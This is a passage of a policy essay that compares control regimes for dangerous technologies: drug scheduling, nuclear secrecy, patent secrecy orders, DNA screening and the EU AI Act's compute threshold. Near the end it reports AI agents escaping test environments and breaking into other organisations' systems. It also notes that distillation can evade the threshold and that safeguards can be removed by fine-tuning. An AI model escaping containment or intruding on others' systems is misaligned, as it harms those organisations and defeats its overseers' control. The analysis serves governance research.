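Cannabis was in Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty alongside heroin for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. In 2019 WHO recommended removing it from that schedule, partly to make medical research easier. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, according to its *Decision 63/17* (2020). If one state had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been a tie. The 1971 treaty requires a larger majority, and the proposal would have fallen nine votes short under that rule.

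The Commission turned down WHO's other five recommendations on cannabis, according to MJBizDaily's *United Nations approves WHO recommendation to reschedule cannabis in historic vote*. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the treaty still limits its use to medicine and science.

Hungary voted against two of the recommendations, breaching an agreed European Union position. In December 2026, after an election brought in a new government, it disavowed those votes, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes* (2026). Votes in a political body are supposed to change with elections, but this means that a classification can depend on which governments hold seats that year, even when WHO's experts have already studied the question.

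### Ketamine: can politicians overrule the scientists?

In March 2014 China proposed putting ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take for pleasure, in Schedule I of the 1971 treaty. WHO advised against any international control, arguing that ketamine abuse was not a global threat to public health and that controls could restrict access to the only anaesthetic and painkiller available in large parts of the developing world. WHO (2015) later repeated these arguments.

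The Commission's members disagreed about whether they were free to list ketamine anyway, so they asked the UN's lawyers. The United Nations' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) concluded that they were, provided they considered all the relevant factors. The lawyers noted that in the 1980s the Commission had rejected several WHO recommendations to add drugs. According to the treaty's official commentary, published in 1976, however, the Commission had no authority to control a substance if WHO found that it lacked the dangerous properties the treaty describes.

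The commentary did not quite settle the matter, because WHO had objected over the size of the problem and the drawbacks of control, without calling ketamine harmless. The treaty lets the Commission weigh such drawbacks. Martin Jelsma of the Transnational Institute, which campaigns for drug policy reform, called the lawyers' argument confusing in *The ketamine controversy, continued* (2015) and feared a precedent for bypassing expert advice.

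The lawyers also pointed out that if a member challenged the Commission's authority to list a drug, the Commission itself would vote on the challenge. Limits on a body's power are weak when that body rules on them itself, even if another body supplies the facts.

China then asked for ketamine to be placed in Schedule IV, the lightest category. In March 2015 the Commission postponed its decision, and that December WHO advised against control for the fourth time since 2006. Ketamine remains outside the treaties. Britain controls it at home, and the British government's drug advisory body, the ACMD, has suggested that ministers consider backing another WHO review.

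### Coca leaf: listed for what people can make from it

The 1961 treaty puts coca leaf in Schedule I with cocaine, although the leaf typically contains only 0.2 to 0.8 per cent cocaine and chewing it has a mild effect comparable to that of coffee. Indigenous peoples of the Andes have used it for thousands of years. Bolivia requested a review in 2023, and outside academics spent a year reviewing the scientific literature and found no evidence of meaningful harm to public health.

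WHO's expert committee nevertheless decided in October 2025 that coca leaf should stay in Schedule I. WHO (2026) accepted that traditional chewing and coca tea did not appear to pose significant risks, but stressed how easily and profitably people could turn the leaf into cocaine. The 1961 treaty allows a substance to be controlled because it can be converted into a listed drug. The consultants of 1946 classified uranium mining as dangerous on similar grounds.

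Jelsma (2026) objected in *The World Health Organization coca review* that other articles of the drug treaties control coca growing and cocaine production, and would still do so if coca leaf were removed from the schedules. The committee did not explain why removal would weaken those controls, which is a serious gap. Jelsma also argued that the cocaine market has grown despite the listing, but this argument is weaker because the market might have grown faster if the leaf had not been listed.

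Since WHO recommended no change, the Commission had nothing to vote on at its March 2026 meeting. Requiring both bodies to approve any change to the 1961 lists helps prevent hasty additions, but it also makes old mistakes as hard to correct. The 14 experts on WHO's committee could keep the leaf under worldwide control by themselves, and they did so because of drug trafficking, not because the leaf itself had harmed anyone's health.

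According to Jelsma, the committee was advised on treaty law by observers from the International Narcotics Control Board and the UN drugs office, which both have a role in making the existing controls work. Jelsma also reports that American threats to cut WHO's funding prevented publication of a WHO study, completed in 1995, that found no negative health effects from traditional coca use. The listing process can therefore come under pressure well before anyone votes.

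### New drugs and chemical families

Chemists can make new drugs faster than the UN can list them. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, 118 of them identified for the first time. The Commission added three substances to the schedules in March 2026. In March 2015, it added ten and declined to add two others, according to UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs places 10 NPS under international control* (2015).

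The gap is less alarming than it looks because many new drugs disappear before many people use them. Removals are much rarer than additions. The UN's lawyers mentioned one from 1991, when the Commission unanimously followed WHO's advice to remove a substance from the 1971 treaty.

Some governments now control whole chemical families. In July 2025 China did this for nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids that can be extremely potent. Two of the three substances the Commission added the following March were nitazenes, but it had to list them one at a time.

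UNODC reported that after China's rule took effect, laboratories detected more of another opioid family, the orphines. Ten countries have reported one of these, cychlorphine, and investigators have found it in 78 fatal overdoses. In mouse studies, it suppressed breathing at lower doses than fentanyl. It had been spreading on illicit markets since 2024, so China's rule cannot explain the whole increase. But banning one family may encourage suppliers to move to another that is no safer.

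A family definition also covers compounds that nobody has tested. Britain's drug advisers recommended adding one more chemical group to the definition of ketamine's relatives, which would cover a drug already on European markets and related ones that might appear later. They would put all these compounds in the British schedule for drugs with no legitimate medicinal use. None has such a use today, but some might turn out to be useful, as ketamine is as an anaesthetic. In 1997, Spain proposed broader group controls under the 1971 treaty, and WHO advised against some of them.

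Since 2024, Singapore has gone further by controlling substances according to their effect on the mind, regardless of their chemical structure. Such a law does not become outdated when a chemist alters a molecule. But it needs exemptions for things like alcohol and medicines, and whoever grants the exemptions takes over the power to classify.

### Research on listed drugs

Laboratories may study even the most strictly controlled drugs, but for a drug in Schedule I of the 1971 treaty they need a special licence or prior authorisation, and only government bodies or specifically authorised people can import it. Each step takes time and money, so a researcher with a choice of topics may pick an easier one.

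Psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, but human trials then almost stopped for decades. The treaty is only part of the reason. The American drug law of 1962 made trials harder, and LSD's manufacturer stopped supplying the drug a few years later, still before the treaty existed. Nobody can say how many trials the schedules prevented, because trials that researchers never proposed leave no record.

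Recent reforms have made research or prescribing easier without taking drugs off the list. In July 2025 a US law permanently put the fentanyl family in the country's strictest drug schedule and let some researchers get permission faster to study drugs in that schedule. Since 2023 Australia has let authorised psychiatrists prescribe MDMA and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms.

A narrow global enforcer could not always copy these exemptions. Drug laws mainly aim to stop people from taking drugs outside medicine, and licensed laboratories do little to undermine that aim. But a disaster involving a mirror bacterium or an engineered plague might start in a licensed laboratory.

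### Giving an enforcer someone else's list

If a separate body decides what is listed, an enforcer cannot extend its own mandate whenever it sees a new threat or wants more power. But the drug treaties do not impose this limit on the countries that enforce them. The 1971 treaty allows states to apply stricter controls than it requires, which is why Britain can control ketamine and China can ban a family of opioids. The international list is only a minimum for states, whereas a global enforcer would have to be barred from acting against anything unlisted.

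The two jobs would also need different people. The governments that vote in the Commission also command the police, and the Commission oversees the UN drugs office. A global enforcer would probably know more about secret laboratories than anyone else, so the listing body would be tempted to rely on its evidence, and the enforcer could then shape the list without having a vote. The listing body would therefore need its own scientists and investigators, and a budget that neither the enforcer nor any single government could cut.

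Separating these roles also takes time. WHO's experts met in October 2025 and the Commission voted the following March. Controls on the new opioids took effect as soon as states received notice, but those on a synthetic cannabinoid added under the 1971 treaty took effect 180 days later. The 1961 treaty partly remedies the delay by letting the Commission order provisional controls while it waits for a full assessment. A global enforcer could similarly be allowed to stop unlisted work for a few weeks, much as a proposed treaty on superintelligence would give its director-general emergency powers. The ban should lapse unless the listing body confirms it, and the enforcer should not be able to renew it alone.

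Separating listing from enforcement matters only if the enforcer has to follow the list. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018 while still a party to the 1961 treaty. The International Narcotics Control Board objected, but nobody could make Canada comply. Canada enforced less than the list required, but an enforcer stronger than every other body could go beyond what its list allowed, and no court could stop it.

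The founders could divide the enforcer's strength, such as by giving each region a force with its own commander, so that no commander could defy the listing body alone. This would make a seizure of power harder, but the enforcer would also be slower and easier to obstruct. If the list were public, officers could see when an order went beyond it and refuse to obey. A force of machines would have this safeguard only if its designers built in the same refusal.

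Even an obedient enforcer would have to interpret the list. If it could decide for itself which materials were "convertible" into a banned weapon, or which compounds belonged to a banned family, it could expand its power without adding an entry. The listing body or an independent court would have to settle those questions, and the enforcer would have to wait for a ruling before acting against the disputed work, unless its short emergency power applied.

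## Nuclear secrets: banning knowledge without revealing it

Publishing the drug schedules does little harm, because learning that heroin is on a list doesn't help anyone make it. But for some knowledge, a precise description of the danger is most of what a malicious person needs. An enforcer dealing with such an information hazard might have to forbid research without telling anyone what was wrong with it.

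### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom illustrates the problem with an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

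Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have agreed without an explanation, and explaining would have spread the secret. Suppose he had instead persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Officials could not have justified the ban in detail to voters or courts. Universities would have closed their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was. Some would have worked it out and told colleagues, and an opponent of the ban might have published it. Scientists abroad would have discovered it for themselves.

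The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 100 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 500 people it is more than 99 per cent. Even if everyone means well, the person who worries least about the risk can decide for everybody, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues named the "unilateralist's curse".

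A global enforcer could extend the ban to scientists abroad, but physicists around the world would try to guess what was being hidden. It could instead try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but that would mean giving up most of modern life. Bostrom considers censorship at best a temporary measure.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The United States has had a milder version of this problem since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of that year made nuclear weapons information "born secret" by creating a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy, unless officials have released it. The rule applies even to what a private person works out alone from library books. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on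 paper from public sources, and the government classified the result.

The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 restrict nuclear knowledge by default. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that they were the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The law reveals little because it names a whole subject without identifying the facts that matter most.

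It also left honest scientists unsure what they could discuss. In the early years, some feared that publishing any finding might be a crime, and critics urged the government to publish detailed lists of the data that were not restricted. Such a list would reveal less than a list of restricted data, though a careful reader could still look for clues in what it left out.

The section of the law on *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to decide "from time to time" what can safely be published, and to keep the restricted category under "continuous review". Congress assumed, at least for nuclear information, that classification would never be finished.

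Officials have relaxed the rule for some early research. Scientists may explore most new ways of separating isotopes openly and without permission until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of bomb material. Once the work succeeds, they have to stop talking about it, and colleagues may notice the silence.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 The Progressive, a left-wing American magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had never had access to classified weapons documents. For six months he visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, interviewed employees and pieced together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. When a congressman submitted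 some of Morland's questions about plutonium production, the department classified the questions. Morland and the magazine's editors hoped that removing the mystery around nuclear weapons would encourage public debate and help disarmament.

In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he issued a longer-lasting injunction.

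Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that would not work. He recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody had noticed for about a year.

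Warren also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that if he wrongly allowed publication, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning can justify a ban even when the probability of harm is tiny, if the possible loss is enormous. Warren never estimated the probability, and the government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs spreading.

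The lawsuit gave information away. Without it, readers could not have known whether a journalist with so little scientific training had got the design right. To win the injunction, officials had to argue that he largely had. Warren then wrote in a public ruling that the article was more comprehensive and accurate than anything in the open literature. In April a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had confirmed things nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley published it.

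Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had meanwhile organised a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. If officials react only to correct designs, anyone can submit guesses and learn from the reaction which ones are correct. Officials can refuse to comment on any design, right or wrong, but they cannot ask a court for an injunction without giving a reason.

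In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from Hansen setting out what he had deduced. The government then dropped its case, arguing that there was no longer a secret to protect. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the 1 October entry from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records only a dismissal. No court has ever ruled on whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as secret from the moment that person thinks of them. Morland's article became the cover story of the November issue, according to The Progressive.

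The editors had meant to print the article in May, so the government delayed it by about six months. Warren was right to argue that even a short delay can matter with weapons of this kind. But the lawsuit also drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have attracted by itself.

### Patents that nobody may read

A second American system extends secrecy to inventions of every kind. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if a government agency decides that publication would harm national security. The inventor then cannot publish the invention or receive the patent. An order lasts for one year, but the government may renew it each year if an agency says the national interest still requires it (Federal Register, 2025).

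The number of orders has grown steadily. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024. A year later there were 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a talk on patent law. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, the government imposed 674 new orders and rescinded 81.

Most of these inventions seem to have military uses, and many come from government-funded work. Of the 356 orders imposed in fiscal 2024, 145 were of a type that mainly restricts disclosures that would violate export controls. The growth is therefore not evidence of abuse. But the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government had not released its criteria, so outsiders could not judge how far the secrecy extended.

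Each year a few orders, which officials call "John Doe" orders, go to private inventors who had no government support. There were 18 in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these orders might violate the constitutional right to free speech, but found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court on those grounds. An inventor can ask the patent office to lift an order and, if refused, appeal within the same agency. Inventors can also avoid the system by not applying for a patent, a loophole that a narrow global enforcer could hardly allow.

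### How much of the list to publish

The founders of a global enforcer could require it to publish a precise list of forbidden research. Honest scientists would know what to avoid, their lawyers could dispute an entry, and the public could see whether the enforcer exceeded its mandate. For most dangers this is the best choice. But a precise entry for Bostrom's easy bomb would have to mention the glass, the metal and the battery, which would give anyone who wanted to destroy a city a place to start.

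If the list were secret, scientists could not obey it, because they would learn of a prohibition only when an inspector arrived. They also could not prepare a defence without knowing the charge. The visit itself would reveal that they were close to something dangerous. To avoid giving that hint, the enforcer would have to make projects fail without admitting that it had intervened, perhaps by arranging for grants to fall through or equipment to break. The scientists could never appeal, because they would not know that anyone had stopped them. Bostrom's machine singleton, almost undetectable in daily life, might be able to intervene this covertly.

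The remaining option is to publish a category broad enough to hide the detail, as with Restricted Data. The more harmless research the category forbids, the better it hides the detail. Suppose one line of research in a field leads to a catastrophic weapon, and a skilled group needs a month to check each line. If the enforcer bans only the dangerous line, the group can identify it in a month. If the enforcer also bans 99 harmless lines that look equally suspicious, the group will need about four years on average.

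The protection is also weaker if several groups divide the work. Ten groups would take less than six months on average. To restore the four years, the enforcer would have to ban about ten times as many lines, or 1,000 in all. This might be justified, since a ban on a single line would have protected nobody and four years could be enough to build a defence.

Secrecy can turn a narrow mandate into a broad ban even when officials are honest and want to forbid as little as possible. It also makes a dishonest ban harder to detect, because an official who wants to suppress a rival's research can say, as an honest one would, that the reason is too dangerous to disclose. Officials already tend to classify too much when they can explain their decisions to one another, and a global enforcer keeping its reasons secret could not explain its decisions to anyone affected.

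### Checking orders against a hidden list

A list can be both precise and secret if a machine applies it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the published genomes of known pathogens. But a list that included newly recognised dangers would show a terrorist what to order. SecureDNA, a nonprofit screening system that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt helped develop, lets companies check orders against a list they cannot read.

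The operators cut each dangerous sequence into short fragments, use a secret key to turn each fragment into a meaningless code, and store only the codes in the database. When an order arrives, the company's software cuts it up in the same way, disguises the fragments and sends them to several servers, each holding part of the key. Together the servers produce the codes for these fragments without seeing the fragments themselves, and the system looks for those codes in the database. Someone who stole the database could not read it, and the operator of a single server could not test guesses about what it contains. The method also keeps customers' designs private.

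This kind of screening lets the authority hide one entry without forbidding a whole field. Most customers never encounter the list, and they can keep ordering harmless sequences that resemble a dangerous one. A malicious customer could still test guesses by seeing which sequences are refused, as in Hansen's competition, so the operators have to verify customers' identities and limit how many sequences each can check.

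The method depends on a checkpoint that everyone must pass. It suits DNA because most laboratories order theirs from specialised companies, and each order contains the exact sequence. It would not stop someone from making the easy bomb, whose ingredients are in every house, or from explaining an idea to a friend. An enforcer that wanted to use hidden lists widely would first have to create more checkpoints, for example by forbidding laboratories to own DNA synthesis machines, so even a narrow list could come with broad control over equipment.

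Customers also cannot tell whether an entry belongs on a hidden list. The operators could add a harmless sequence by mistake or to hurt a competitor, and the customer would see only a refusal.

### Reviewers who can see the secret

Somebody independent therefore needs access to the evidence. In 1979, Warren offered to appoint a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearance, to negotiate with both sides over the disputed passages and report back in ten days. He took the idea of a settlement from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that similar disputes could arise in other fields, such as recombinant DNA. The two sides did not agree to the panel, so Warren issued the injunction.

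The rest of the case shows why clearance is an awkward solution. Morland and the editors declined it because it required them to sign agreements that restricted what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted it and attended the closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what they had heard, so Morland and the editors never saw the most important evidence against them.

Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, helped them more because he knew enough to contest the government's technical claims. He had already been campaigning quietly to declassify one of the disputed ideas because civilian researchers needed it for work on fusion energy. He was the only expert on the magazine's side with direct experience of weapons design.

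A global enforcer's reviewers would need similar knowledge, and most people who have it would probably work for the enforcer. Its founders could reserve places among the reviewers for scientists from the restricted field and pay them independently. Five reviewers who each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking would add about 5 percentage points to the risk of exposure. That would be acceptable for most secrets, but it might be too much for something as dangerous as the easy bomb.

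Reviewers could at least publish figures that reveal no secrets, such as how many hidden entries exist, how many people the enforcer has stopped, and how often the reviewers disagreed with it. The patent office's figures on secrecy orders are a partial example. They show that the total keeps rising, though not whether any order was justified.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Cryptographers have faced this problem since the 1970s. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, warned an engineering society that publishing encryption research might break export law. The NSA considered asking Congress for new powers but settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined the dispute alongside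 patent secrecy and Restricted Data. The voluntary system lasted about a decade, then collapsed as the field grew and businesses began to need encryption.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

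A warning without details can work here because those at risk, such as banks, can replace their old algorithms without knowing which are weak. Secrecy is unnecessary when an attack affects no system in use, which is why Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail in July. The easy bomb would be a much harder case, since people could not protect a city by replacing something in it.

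The vagueness caused problems. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners could not tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Some organisations may also rush to replace sound algorithms.

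Other researchers learned even from this careful announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and that they need not look in the post-quantum standards. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third group might do so. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. The two companies can reasonably hope to give defenders a head start, but they cannot count on keeping the secret for long.

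The companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That category has to be much broader than the weaknesses they found, because if a model refused only requests close to a hidden weakness, people could locate the weakness from its refusals. But cryptographers test their systems by trying to break them, which the companies themselves called best practice, so the safeguards may also obstruct people trying to find and fix flaws.

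The case for this secrecy should weaken as organisations change their systems, although messages already recorded could remain exposed. Publication would then let independent cryptographers check the findings and let the owners of unaffected systems learn that they had been safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they will publish. An enforcer's founders could require every secret entry to include a condition for its safe release, such as the completion of a defence, and have cleared reviewers check each year whether it had been met.

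## The EU AI Act: when the danger lies in general-purpose capability

Anthropic's Claude models found the two cryptographic attacks that the company described in July 2026, and people use the same family of models to write letters, plan lessons and build websites. Such models don't fit well on a list of dangerous products, because the harm they can do depends on what people use them for. They are an enabling capability, a general ability or tool that makes many other technologies possible. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts the most capable general-purpose models in a special class, regardless of how customers use them.

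### From a compute count to a classification

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under *Article 51* of the European Commission's consolidated text, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, one of the law's explanatory notes, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The test compares models with one another, so officials do not have to show that a model could cause any particular disaster.

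Comparing capabilities is slow and open to argument, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The count covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would be just over it.

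*Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the model's size, test results, autonomy and access to tools, and whether it handles unusual kinds of data such as biological sequences. They also include popularity, and the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can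 use it.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" under *Article 90*. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to agree with the panel. Unlike the drug treaties, the Act lets one institution both classify and enforce, though companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

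A company whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of classified models while protecting trade secrets.

Lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member state governments objects. The EU's Joint Research Centre published six studies on classifying and evaluating models in October 2025, some on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

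### Duties instead of a ban

Classification adds duties for the largest models, but anyone may still train or sell them by default, without an official's prior approval. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists these duties. A company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

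The Commission can still act against an individual model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The mandate is much broader than preventing catastrophe. *Recital 110* mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but also disinformation, discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. This breadth does limited damage while classification mainly leads to paperwork and testing. If a global enforcer banned every model in the class, the same definition would give it control over much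 of the software industry.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

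In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations might open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. None of these steps designates a model, and the known disagreements are about what the companies did, not how their models are classified.

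The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's development, so each side can find support in the text. The exemption makes sense in a law about products, but a narrow global enforcer could hardly copy it, since a dangerous model might do its damage before anyone offered it for sale.

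The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because companies often keep their training compute secret. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, though it had to estimate the compute for many of them. Companies have trained many more large models since then, so the total must now be higher.

The AI Office also depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena wants them to disclose these choices in a common format so that officials could compare safety claims across companies.

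### Why the law counts operations

Compute is a convenient proxy for danger because officials can apply it before they know what a model can do, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. DATUREX's *Recital 112* notes that companies reserve computers well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

The threshold also affects few researchers, because in 2025 a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of dollars, which few universities could afford. Larger models trained by similar methods tend to be more capable, so a single compute threshold covers most of the models worth examining and few others.

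Other governments have set different compute thresholds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used the same threshold but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Crossing a threshold under these laws triggers reporting or safety duties, whereas a proposed treaty against superintelligence would use compute limits to ban training.

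### How the proxy fails

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a model that took 10^25 operations four years earlier using one sixty-fourth as many, about 1.6 × 10^23. To cover models with the same abilities, the Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold.

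But the Act measures capability against the most advanced models, which keep improving. The Commission might have to *raise* the threshold under this test, because a model trained with 10^25 operations falls further behind the leaders each year. The export limits on computer speed rose in much the same way. Raising the threshold would release older models from control although they had become no safer, which may be acceptable if society has adapted to them in the meantime. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic is dangerous whatever its rank among other models, so an enforcer would need a fixed standard of danger.

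Distillation is another way around the threshold. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to imitate the answers. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on that text adds only 6 × 10^22. Even if the developer counts the operations used to generate the text, as the Act requires, the total is about a fifth of the threshold, unless the developer also counts those used to train the large model. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may keep the particular skill that matters.

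The count also excludes computation used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, or if its user runs it many times. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and the user can recognise a correct solution, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success. The training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or 300, so a classification based on training compute alone cannot reflect this difference.

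Someone who downloads a model may be able to remove its safeguards with very little further training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. This spares thousands of small developers from writing safety reports, but a few of them might make a model much more dangerous without coming near the threshold.

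The Commission can correct some of these errors by designating individual models. To do this well, officials would have to keep testing models below the threshold, which is work the threshold was meant to save them. They also could not designate a narrow biological design tool, however dangerous, because the systemic-risk class covers only general-purpose models.

### One model, many hazards

A single general-purpose model might contribute to very different dangers, even if its developer didn't build it for any of those purposes. The dangers listed in Recital 110 include help with developing chemical and nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and interfering with critical infrastructure.

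An official who tried to control the design of toxic molecules by listing specialised programs, such as the drug-discovery model in the 2022 demonstration, would miss a general-purpose model that had learned to do the same work.

All the control lists in the earlier cases are based on the assumption that catastrophic danger comes from discrete technologies, such as an enrichment plant, a nerve agent or a mirror bacterium. If one AI model can contribute to a chemical weapon, a cyberattack and an engineered pathogen, an authority that lists only those three hazards leaves the model itself uncontrolled, and the model may also contribute to another hazard that nobody has thought of.

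Listing the source is far more intrusive, because more than a billion people use AI. If one user in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a billion users would include about 1,000 such people. A ban would take the tool away from them and from the other 999,999,000, and the world would lose the medicines and defences that the others might have produced with it.

### Controlling the scarce ingredient

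Knowledge and skill are seldom enough to cause a catastrophe. Making a nuclear bomb also requires fissile material, and building a virus from a digital sequence usually requires buying DNA. An authority can control such materials, equipment and services much more narrowly. The consultants of 1946 proposed a monopoly on uranium mining and enrichment, but not on electricity, although the enrichment plants used enormous amounts of it.

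The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a related view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model asked to write a polite email to an employee cannot distinguish a colleague from a fraudster, because the words may be identical. They concluded that people should look for defences mainly outside the model, for instance in email filters.

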